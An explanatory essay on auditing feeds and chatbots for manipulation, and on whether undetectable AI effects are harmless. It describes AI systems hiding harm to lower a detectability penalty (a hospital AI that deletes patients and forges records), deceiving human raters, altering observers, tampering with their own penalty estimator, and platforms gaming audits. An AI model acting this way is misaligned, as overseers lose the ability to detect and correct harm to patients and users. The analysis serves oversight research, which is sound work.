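The audit enforces rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for inputs x and x′". An input is everything the platform uses to choose a feed, such as the user's past clicks and list of friends. In one of Cen and Shah's examples, the articles a user sees with medical advice on COVID-19 should not depend on whether the user leans left or right. The auditor can test this with invented users who differ only in their politics.

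"Similarly" needs a definition, because two feeds with no posts in common may have the same effect, while a single post may change someone's mind. Cen and Shah base their definition on the decisions of two hypothetical, identical people, one of whom reads the feed for x and the other the feed for x′. Both then face the same choices, such as whether to get vaccinated or where to eat. The algorithm is decision-robust if, for any set of choices, nobody could confidently conclude from the two people's decisions that the inputs were different.

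To turn this into a test, Cen and Shah describe each post by numbers, such as its political slant. They treat the m posts in a feed as independent draws from a probability distribution whose parameters, θ(x), depend on the input. The auditor then has to choose between two hypotheses:

H₀: θ(x) = θ(x′)

H₁: θ(x) ≠ θ(x′)

The input can affect decisions only through the feed, so the decisions can't reveal more about the input than the feed does. Post-processing preserves differential privacy for the same reason. The auditor can therefore compare the feeds without observing the users' decisions.

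### The test and its threshold

For each pair of inputs, the auditor takes three steps:

1. Run the algorithm on x and x′ to get two feeds.
2. Estimate the parameters behind each feed, θ̂ and θ̂′.
3. Fail the platform if (θ̂ − θ̂′)ᵀ I(θ̂) (θ̂ − θ̂′) ≥ (2/m) × χ²_r(1 − ε).

The left side is the squared difference between the estimates, weighted by the Fisher information I, which measures how much information each post provides about the parameters. The right side uses χ²_r(1 − ε), the 1 − ε quantile of the chi-squared distribution with r degrees of freedom, where r is the number of parameters. With this threshold, two long feeds from the same distribution fail the test with probability ε.

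Suppose the only feature is political slant, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the auditor compares its average in the two feeds. Then I and r are both 1, and for ε = 0.05 the chi-squared value is 3.84. The platform fails if the averages differ by at least the square root of 7.68/m. This threshold is about 0.28 for feeds of 100 posts and 0.028 for feeds of 10,000.

Cen and Shah's main theorem is that, as the number of posts grows, the test has at most an ε chance of failing an algorithm that treats both inputs alike. The theorem assumes that posts are independent and that their distribution belongs to a well-behaved family, such as the normal distributions. When the family has a single parameter, no unbiased test with the same rate of false alarms detects more real differences.

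A smaller tolerance ε makes this audit more lenient, because it allows fewer false alarms, whereas in differential privacy a smaller ε is stricter. Lowering ε to 0.001 raises the threshold for 100 posts from 0.28 to 0.47. An auditor who tests many pairs also has to trade false alarms against leniency, because false alarms accumulate. With 20 independent pairs at ε = 0.05, an algorithm that treats everyone alike has a 64% chance of failing at least one test.

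### What a pass means

Cen and Shah conclude that if a platform passes the audit, any user would make practically indistinguishable decisions after either feed. The theorem doesn't support this, because it limits false alarms but not missed differences. In an example worked out for this reference, each feed has 100 posts and the expected average slants of the two feeds differ by 0.2. The audit passes this platform about 71% of the time. Suppose a user gets vaccinated if the average slant of the feed is above the midpoint between the two expected values. The average of 100 posts typically misses its expected value by 0.1, so this user gets vaccinated 16% of the time after one feed and 84% of the time after the other.

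Seeing one person decide yes and another decide no would not be enough to show that the inputs differed, so the algorithm may still count as decision-robust. But seeing the decisions of 20 people in each situation, each shown a new feed, would almost certainly be enough. A guarantee about one pair of users therefore provides little assurance about a platform with millions.

The user in this example is also the one the audit should protect best. Under further assumptions, Cen and Shah show that the estimates in step 2 correspond to the beliefs of the "most gullible user", who takes everything in the feed at face value. They illustrate this with a feed that exaggerates the chance of rain. Users who always expect rain, or who put little trust in forecasts, take an umbrella with or without the exaggeration. Only the gullible user's decision depends on the feed. They argue that if this user is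 safe, all other users are too.

The test also misses any difference that the model leaves out. The model treats posts as independent draws, so the test can't detect differences in their order. An adviser who always lists a fund's good years first would look the same as one who lists the years at random. A rule that compares two users also permits a platform to manipulate everyone in the same way, as does differential privacy for each user.

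### A feed that the user chose

Comparing the feed with a harmless one would close this last gap. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes comparing each user's feed with a baseline feed of content that the user has agreed to see. On Twitter, this could be posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. The default baseline is a random selection of posts from such sources. The platform may add advertisements and suggestions, as long as the resulting feed passes the audit.

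American law is one reason for this choice. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and courts tend to strike down rules that lead platforms to remove lawful speech. Cen and colleagues argue that a single legal standard for acceptable content would therefore probably fail, while a standard that each user sets would not.

The auditor receives the two feeds in random order, so the auditor doesn't know which is the baseline, and applies nearly the same test as before. The platform fails if the difference is too large when weighted by either feed's Fisher information. With n invented users, the false alarm rate for each user can be at most 1/n.

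This baseline reflects users' choices, including bad ones. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that if someone enjoys conspiracy theories, the baseline feed will contain them and the platform may keep showing them. They recommend combining the audit with other rules. The accounts someone follows may also result from the platform's earlier suggestions, in which case the baseline already contains some of the influence the audit is supposed to measure.

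### Cost and variety

Cen and Shah define the cost of a rule as the platform's highest possible reward without the rule minus the highest possible reward with it. The reward could be revenue, clicks or anything else. They prove that the cost can be zero if the platform can lower the Fisher information using a parameter that doesn't affect the reward.

In the paper's example, suppose the reward depends on the average slant of a feed but not on how widely the posts vary around it. The Fisher information about the average is 1 divided by the variance, so the average is harder to estimate in a more varied feed. With 100 posts, ε = 0.05 and an auditor who estimates both the average and the variance, two feeds of variance 1 can pass the audit with averages up to 0.35 apart. If both have variance 4, the averages can be up to 0.69 apart. A platform that profits from the larger difference can keep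 it and still pass by adding posts from both ends of the spectrum.

Cen and Shah welcome this result because it gives platforms a reason to show left-leaning users some right-leaning articles and vice versa. But the same variety lets the platform push the two groups' averages twice as far apart. An individual reader may hardly notice the larger push, but it remains in the average over a million readers.

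Cen and colleagues simulated the version with a baseline feed, using a baseline average of 0 and variance of 1, 30 posts per feed, and a 1% false alarm rate. They generated 1,000 feeds for each combination of average and variance. Feeds with little variety failed more often than varied ones, and raising the variance slightly above 1 helped a feed with a shifted average pass. The table, calculated here from their formula, shows the largest shift in the average that passes if the auditor's estimates are exact.

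| Variance of the platform's feed | Largest shift that passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 |

The audit therefore discourages echo chambers, but it doesn't reward much more variety than the baseline has. No feed with a shift above 0.78 passes, however varied it is, because the test also uses the baseline's Fisher information. This contradicts Cen and colleagues' claim that the cost can still be zero under the earlier conditions. Their proof relies on making both feeds more varied. A platform can do this when it controls both feeds, but it doesn't control the user's baseline. If the most profitable shift is 1, this audit costs the platform money.

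### Feeds over time

A platform could pass a single audit and behave differently the next day. The order of posts may also matter. Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, therefore model a feed as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each kind of post depends on the post before it. Let Q_u(i, j) be the probability that user u sees a post of kind j after one of kind i, and P_u(i, j) the same probability in a reference feed that serves only the user's interests. They measure the platform's influence on U users by

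V = (1/U) × Σ over u of max over i of Σ over j of | P_u(i, j) − Q_u(i, j) |

The innermost sum is twice the total variation distance. Suppose each post in the reference feed is equally likely to be angry or calm, regardless of the posts before it. The platform's feed also has equal numbers of angry and calm posts, but each post has a 90% chance of being the same kind as the last, so users see long runs of angry posts. An auditor who only counts angry posts finds no difference between the feeds, even though V is 0.8.

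The auditor must decide whether V is at most ε₁ or at least ε₂, where ε₁ < ε₂, and be right with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike Cen and Shah's theorem, this requirement limits missed violations as well as false alarms. If V lies between the thresholds, the auditor may give either answer.

V is an average over users, whereas Cen and Shah try to protect the most gullible user. Huleihel and Refael give three reasons for averaging. Anyone can create fake accounts that behave more gullibly than any real person. The hypothetical most gullible user may also be so extreme that harmless platforms keep failing the audit. And if a platform fails whenever that user's opinion shifts slightly, the audit doesn't allow for opinions that change slowly and naturally.

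But an average can hide strong influence on a few people. Huleihel and Refael admit that a platform could pick out a small number of voters who might tip an election, promote one candidate to them, and show everyone else the reference feed. If the platform does this to 1,000 of a million users, V can't exceed 0.002, even if those 1,000 feeds have nothing in common with their references.

The audit can also miss personalised influence because of a gap in the proof. The procedure checks one kind of post at a time, adding up the differences over all users. The proof assumes that a large V implies a large average difference for at least one kind of post. Suppose there are ten kinds, and the platform influences a different tenth of its users after each kind, with a difference of 0.8 for those users. V is then 0.8, but the average for each kind is only 0.08, so the audit may pass the platform even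 if ε₂ is 0.5.

Another obstacle is the amount of data the test needs. The auditor needs enough examples of what follows every kind of post, including rare ones, in every user's feed. If one kind makes up one post in 10,000 and the test needs 100 examples, the auditor has to record about a million posts per user. Someone who sees 500 posts a day would take about five and a half years to see a million. The auditor also needs a reference feed for each user over the same period.

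Nobody has yet shown that these audits work on a real platform. Cen and Shah ran no experiments, Cen and colleagues used simulated feeds, and Huleihel and Refael left tests on real content for future work.

### Measuring decisions directly

Researchers who run experiments don't need a model of how feeds affect people, because they can observe people's decisions directly. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. About a third of the participants read the one-sided cards. Another third talked with a model that had a hidden goal and was explicitly told to use manipulative techniques. The rest talked with a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

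Participants then made decisions that they believed were real, such as whether to sign a petition or donate part of a $3 bonus. In the finance studies they could invest a bonus, and in the health studies they could exchange one for a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

Another language model checked the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model with explicit instructions and 8.8% from the model without them. Yet the two models had similar effects on participants. For public policy, both changed beliefs and increased petition signing more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two models. In finance, the explicit instructions made a significant difference to only one of the four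 outcomes, whether participants became more confident of what they already believed. In health, the model without such instructions did worse than the cards on that outcome.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons, so the findings don't show that a technique caused the change.

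An audit of decisions alone could easily reach the same verdict on both models, even though one used manipulative techniques more than three times as often. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of outcomes "persuasive efficacy" because it also includes the effects of honest arguments. However, the lack of significant differences doesn't show that the two models had equal effects. Each condition had only about 1,120 participants per topic, so for an outcome near 50%, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than 6 percentage points.

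The size of an effect also depends on the baseline. The AI had its weakest effects in health, where the cards took the form of focus group reviews and were unusually persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a British study, found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions on political statements 2.94 points (41%) further than a fixed message written by AI. These figures imply that the message moved opinions by about 7 points, so the conversation's effect would be about 10 points if measured against no attempt at persuasion. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the conversations with GPT-4o remained.

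Changing people's opinions does not necessarily change their decisions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both opinions and political behaviour, and found that conversations with AI also had sizeable effects on behaviour. It points out that if the two effects were largely unrelated, comparing methods of persuasion by their effects on opinions alone would reveal little about which methods change behaviour.

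### How many people an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor compares two groups of equal size on a yes-or-no question. In one group, a share p₀ answers yes without the system, and in the other, a share p₁ answers yes with it. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) ] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the two error rates. The table starts from an opinion that 50% of people hold without the system. The last column shows how many more people would hold it if a billion people used the system and the effect were the same for all of them.

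| Change in opinion | People needed per group | Extra people among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 380 | 100 million |
| 1 point | about 39,000 | 10 million |
| 0.1 points | about 3.9 million | 1 million |

Researchers can test fewer people if they question the same people before and after, or use a finer scale than yes or no. But an outside auditor with 1,000 volunteers per group and a single yes-or-no question could reliably detect only a change of about 6 percentage points or more, and 6 points among a billion users is 60 million people.

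The company that runs the system could detect a change of less than 0.01 percentage points if it could compare two halves of its billion users. It may therefore be able to measure an influence on 100,000 people that no outside experiment of realistic size would find. This is an argument for giving auditors access to the company's own experiments, though they would then have to trust its data.

Comparing averages also misses effects that cancel out. If a system makes half its users 10 percentage points more likely to support a policy and the other half 10 points less likely, overall support doesn't change. An auditor can look for these effects within subgroups, but each subgroup then needs as many people as the whole experiment did.

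### The European rule

Like Cen and Shah's definition, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act defines forbidden influence by comparing decisions in two situations. It bans AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". The ban applies only if the technique also materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

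These conditions allow useful influence. In the smoke alarm example, both the honest recall notice and the message that shames parents lead people to replace a faulty alarm, so a test that measured only decisions would flag both. The Act permits the notice because it doesn't impair anyone's ability to decide. It would probably permit the shaming message too, because replacing a faulty alarm harms nobody. The Act therefore doesn't forbid manipulation as such. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, count the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, even when it fails.

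The Act doesn't state a baseline in detail. "Otherwise" could mean without the AI system, or with the same system but without the technique. A chatbot that sells an investment through false urgency may look harmful compared with an honest chatbot but not compared with a human salesperson who uses the same trick. The second reading fits the wording better, because the technique has to cause the decision. To apply it, an auditor would need a version of the system that doesn't use the technique. Akbulut and colleagues' two sets of instructions come close to providing that comparison.

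An auditor may also learn little about any one person from evidence about groups. Suppose 50% of customers buy a product without the technique and 51% buy it with the technique. This shows that at least 1 in 51 buyers would not otherwise have bought it, but not who they are. Such evidence would show that a typical buyer probably would not have bought the product otherwise only if the technique more than doubled the rate of buying. The Act mentions groups as well as individuals, so a regulator may be able to rely on the overall effect.

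The harm condition is the hardest to test before a system goes on sale. Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and fictitious products because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment. They also point out that slight harm to each person may add up to serious harm across a society. If a chatbot costs each of a billion users $1 through a purchase they would not otherwise have made, their combined loss is a billion dollars.

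## Is an undetectable effect a harmless one?

If a chatbot cost a billion users $1 each, few of them would notice, so a large harm can go undetected. Armstrong and Levinstein's example of the forgotten Londoner, by contrast, suggests that whatever leaves no detectable trace probably did little. Whether we can safely infer that an undetected effect is harmless depends on why the observer detects nothing.

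### Absent effects and unseen ones

| Why the observer notices nothing | Example | What would reveal the effect |
|---|---|---|
| There is no effect | The AI did nothing | Nothing |
| The effect is outside the view | The AI pollutes a river that nobody tests | A wider view |
| There are too few samples | A chatbot moves voters by one percentage point | More people |
| Finding the effect takes too much computing | The AI encrypts what it sends | The key, or vastly more computing power |

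A serious harm can be undetectable under the definition in the last row. Suppose a hospital's AI sends a gigabyte of encrypted data to a storage company every night, and an auditor sees only this traffic. In one world, the file is a backup of old staff rotas. In the other, it holds every patient's psychiatric records, and someone at the company who has the key sells them to insurers. If the encryption is secure, the two worlds are computationally indistinguishable to the auditor, even though the total variation distance between them is nearly 1.

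The inference from "undetectable" to "harmless" does hold under strict conditions. Let h be the amount of harm, on a scale from 0 to H, and suppose it depends only on what the observer can see. If d is the total variation distance between the two views, then

| average h with the AI − average h under the baseline | ≤ H × d

This follows because h/H is a test function with values between 0 and 1. The distance has to be very small if the worst harm is very large.

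For observers with limited computing power, the same argument covers only harms that they could calculate from the view. An observer who can calculate h can answer "AI" with probability h/H, so any difference in average harm gives that observer an advantage. The hospital's auditor can't calculate the harm from an encrypted file, so the bound doesn't apply.

### The same death rate, different deaths

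A distance of zero between outcome distributions may not rule out harm either. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive, so an observer who sees only who lives and who dies can't tell the treatments apart, however many patients there are. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it, while treatment 1 kills nobody.

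Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action a by comparing it, person by person, with a default action ā:

harm(a) = average of max( U(ā) − U(a), 0 )

U is how well off the person would be under each action. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the default is no treatment, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Survival statistics can't establish these numbers, because the same statistics are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment. A doctor who examined the bodies might distinguish poisoning from disease, but would be using more information than the survival statistics contain.

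Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to this kind of definition and prefer to call a treatment harmful only if it lowers average well-being. By that standard, an AI that leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged does no harm, no matter whom it makes worse off. They support their objection with an invented trial of tuberculosis treatments, in which outcomes range from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

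| Treatment | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | One-sixth die (1), the rest keep a latent infection (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Half develop extensively drug-resistant disease (2), half recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Five-sixths develop less resistant disease (3), one-sixth recover fully (6) | 3.5 |

At least half of the patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

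This is a good argument against counting victims, but a weaker one against Richens and colleagues. The doctor goes wrong by ignoring how much each patient gains or loses and by changing the baseline at every step. Richens and colleagues' formula accounts for the size of each loss, and with a fixed default it gives every treatment a single number, so its rankings can't be circular. The remaining disagreement is about whether it matters who dies or only how many, and comparing distributions can't settle that.

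### Doing less or hiding more

An encryption scheme has no goals, and its designers want the message to stay hidden. But an AI penalised for detectable effects can improve its score by having fewer effects or by concealing them. For example, a hospital's AI might maximise u − μR, where u is its score for shortening the waiting list and R measures how easily an observer could detect what it did.

| Plan | u | R |
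|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Reschedule appointments | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Delete patients from the list | 1 | 0.9 |
| Delete patients and forge the records | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When μ is below about 0.06, the AI deletes patients openly. Between 0.06 and 19, it deletes them and forges the records, and above 19 it does nothing. No value of μ makes it reschedule appointments. Over most of the range, a stronger penalty only gives the AI more reason to hide what it does.

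This incentive can arise without any impact penalty. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when an AI learns from the ratings of people who see only part of what it does. Its reward then depends on an apparent score:

apparent score = true score + raters' overestimate − raters' underestimate

If training produces an AI that performs worse than the best possible one, raters must still score it at least as high. They must therefore overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they would the best one. Lang and colleagues prove that such an AI makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, or does both. The theorem assumes unlimited training data and raters whose observations contain no random error. Raters who knew exactly how the AI behaves and how the world works would score it correctly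 without watching it, but an auditor with that knowledge would have little need for a test.

An AI can also make its effects harder to detect by changing the observer. In one example from Arbital, an AI paints cars pink and then interferes with people's eyesight so that they don't notice. In another, an AI alters its programmers so that they act as they would have if it had done nothing. In both cases, the AI does more damage by trying to look harmless than by doing the original task.

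An auditor might try to find out how much harm the AI itself expects to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that the AI's outward behaviour narrows the answer to a range, not an exact figure.

### An estimator that nobody can run

The ideal observer in Armstrong and Levinstein's undetectability penalty, P, has unlimited computing power and sees a whole slice of the future, so encryption wouldn't fool it. The AI can know this without breaking the encryption, because it knows what it sent. The same is true of most deliberate concealment, since an AI that forges records knows which ones to check. This is a good reply to the hospital examples, provided that the AI estimates P honestly.

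The reply is weaker for effects that the AI doesn't understand. To show that P couldn't detect its actions, the AI has to rule out every test, including those it can't run, whereas finding one test that works is enough to show that P could. Suppose the AI replaces one water additive with another. Each causes an allergy in a different 1% of people, determined by a genetic pattern too complicated for the AI to find. The AI may attribute both sets of allergies to chance and expect P to see no difference, even though P could identify everyone affected.

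A cautious AI could allow for patterns that it can't find, but if it assumes that P would find one behind every action, every action gets the maximum penalty. The AI can't learn the right amount of caution by checking its predictions against outcomes, as a weather forecaster can, because nobody can run P and the slice of the future may be 50 years away.

The AI also calculates the penalty itself, using its own limited estimator, P′. Armstrong and Levinstein ask what would happen if it modified P′, or merely changed how it processes data before P′ receives them. An AI committed to low impact should make sure its later versions are too, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't find this argument fully reassuring. They recommend defining P′ abstractly, because if it is defined as "the output of that box", the AI can tamper with the box.

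Even a perfect estimate would miss harm that ends before P looks. An AI might withhold painkillers from a dying patient without changing the day the patient dies. If nobody finds out, the effect may be undetectable 50 years later, but the patient still suffered. The forgotten Londoner may also have been cruel to someone who is now forgotten too.

### A stated set of tests

Designers could instead limit the observer to a list of tests that they can actually run. *Outcome Indistinguishability* does this for programs that predict, for example, whether a patient will survive for five years. Let o be what really happens to patient i, and õ an outcome drawn at random using the program's predicted probability. The program passes if, for every test A in the set,

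| Pr( A(i, o) = 1 ) − Pr( A(i, õ) = 1 ) | ≤ ε

The designers have to fix the set of tests in advance, as *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) emphasises when it restates the definition.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* describes a medical board that receives patients' files with either real outcomes or outcomes simulated using a program, and tries to tell which kind it received. The more access the board has to the program, the larger the program may have to be to pass this test. In the table, s is the size of the largest test, d is the length of a patient's description, and c stands for constants that the theorems don't specify.

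| What the board can use besides files and outcomes | Size that is enough to pass |
|---|---|
| Nothing | c × s/ε² |
| The prediction for each patient in the files | c × s/ε² |
| Answers to q questions about any patients it likes | s × q^(c/ε²) |
| The program's code | d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

With ε = 0.1 and c = 1, the first two levels need a program about 100 times the size of the tests. With ten questions, that rises to 10^100 times. These limits hold however complicated the real world is. The method starts with any program, looks for a test that can tell its outcomes from real ones, and corrects the predictions in the direction the test indicates. It repeats these steps for a number of rounds at most proportional to 1/ε².

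*Outcome Indistinguishability* proves that in some cases no fast program can pass tests that question it, whatever method is used to build it, even though every test is fast. The proof relies on the widely held assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that fast randomised algorithms can't solve every problem that a computer with a moderate amount of memory can. The tests are hard to pass because the board can use the program's answers to easy questions to check its answers to harder ones. Since questions allow stronger tests, the paper argues that auditors should be able to query a program and not just read its past predictions.

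No published work found for this reference applies the definition to low impact, but the definition suggests a way to do so. Designers could fit such a program to the world before the AI arrives and use it as the baseline. If a test then finds a difference of t between the world with the AI and the simulated outcomes, the world with the AI differs from the real world without it by at most t + ε on that test. This assumes nothing else has changed in the meantime. The designers would know which harms they had checked for and could carry out the check.

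The result covers only the effects that the tests measure. *Outcome Indistinguishability* describes a population in which half of the people are certain to have some outcome and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient observer can tell which half anyone belongs to. A program that predicts a 50% chance of the outcome for everyone is wrong about every person, yet efficient observers can't refute it. Filters on AI output have a similar limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that efficient filters can't catch all harmful output.

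### Predictions that change the outcome

If a program warns that a student will drop out, teachers may help, and the student may graduate after all. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, extend outcome indistinguishability to such cases. Their program predicts what would happen to person x after each decision that someone might take. Let h be a rule for making decisions, and ℓ a loss function, which scores how bad a result is. For every h and ℓ in the stated sets, the program has to satisfy

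| average of ℓ( x, h(x), y ) − average of ℓ( x, h(x), ỹ ) | ≤ ε

where y is the real outcome after decision h(x) and ỹ is the simulated one. If this also holds for the decisions that the program itself would recommend, then for every loss function in the set, those decisions are within 2ε of the best listed rule. Kim and Perdomo prove that an efficient program of this kind always exists. Its size grows in proportion to 1/ε² and polynomially with the number of possible decisions and the size of the rules and loss functions.

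One of their examples also shows that a list of tests can miss a large effect. In a version with schools, there are two types of student and two types of help. Students have a 90% chance of graduating if they get the help that suits them and a 10% chance if they get the other. When the school assigns help at random, the graduation rate is 50% for each type of student and for each type of help. Tests that measure the effect of student type and help type separately therefore detect nothing, while a test of the combination detects a difference of 80 percentage points.

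A school could use the same program to learn how to get 90% of its students to graduate or how to get 90% to fail. Kim and Perdomo deliberately allow loss functions with opposite aims, so passing their tests doesn't show that an AI will steer people towards anything good.

The method's assumptions also fit manipulation poorly. It covers only yes-or-no outcomes, and it assumes that decisions change what happens to people but not what they are like beforehand. An adviser who gradually changes users' beliefs and tastes violates the second assumption. The learning method also needs data from randomly assigned decisions, so someone would have to send manipulative messages to people chosen at random.

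### A cure that patients notice

A detectable effect can be welcome. Arbital points out that if an AI cures cancer, patients feel better, hospitals lose income and the population grows. An AI with a penalty on detectable effects would have a reason to stop patients from noticing they were well. Typical results aren't always the best either. Arbital notes that when an AI shuts down a nuclear power plant, people would want it to err on the side of releasing too little radioactivity rather than aim for the usual amount.

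An effect can be safer because it is easy to detect. If a hospital's AI changes a patient's dose and records the change, a doctor can reverse it. A hidden change of the same size is more dangerous, but a penalty on detectability would favour it.

Detectability can still be one condition among several. A hospital could require that its tests find no changes the AI failed to report, and judge the reported changes by a separate standard, because detectability does not determine what counts as harm. The predicate φ that Villa and colleagues use is a standard of this kind, since it refers to harm directly.

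A detected change can also serve as a warning sign, as long as the AI gains nothing by avoiding detection. Suppose 10 of an AI's 1,000 plans are harmful, and the tests detect 9 of these along with half of the 990 harmless ones. A detected plan then has a 1.8% chance of being harmful and an undetected one a 0.2% chance, so investigators should start with the detected plans. If the AI learns to hide harmful plans, so that the tests detect only one of the ten, these figures are reversed, and investigators who start with the detected plans will be checking the less risky ones first. Designers who want to keep the warning useful should therefore leave the test results out of the AI's reward.
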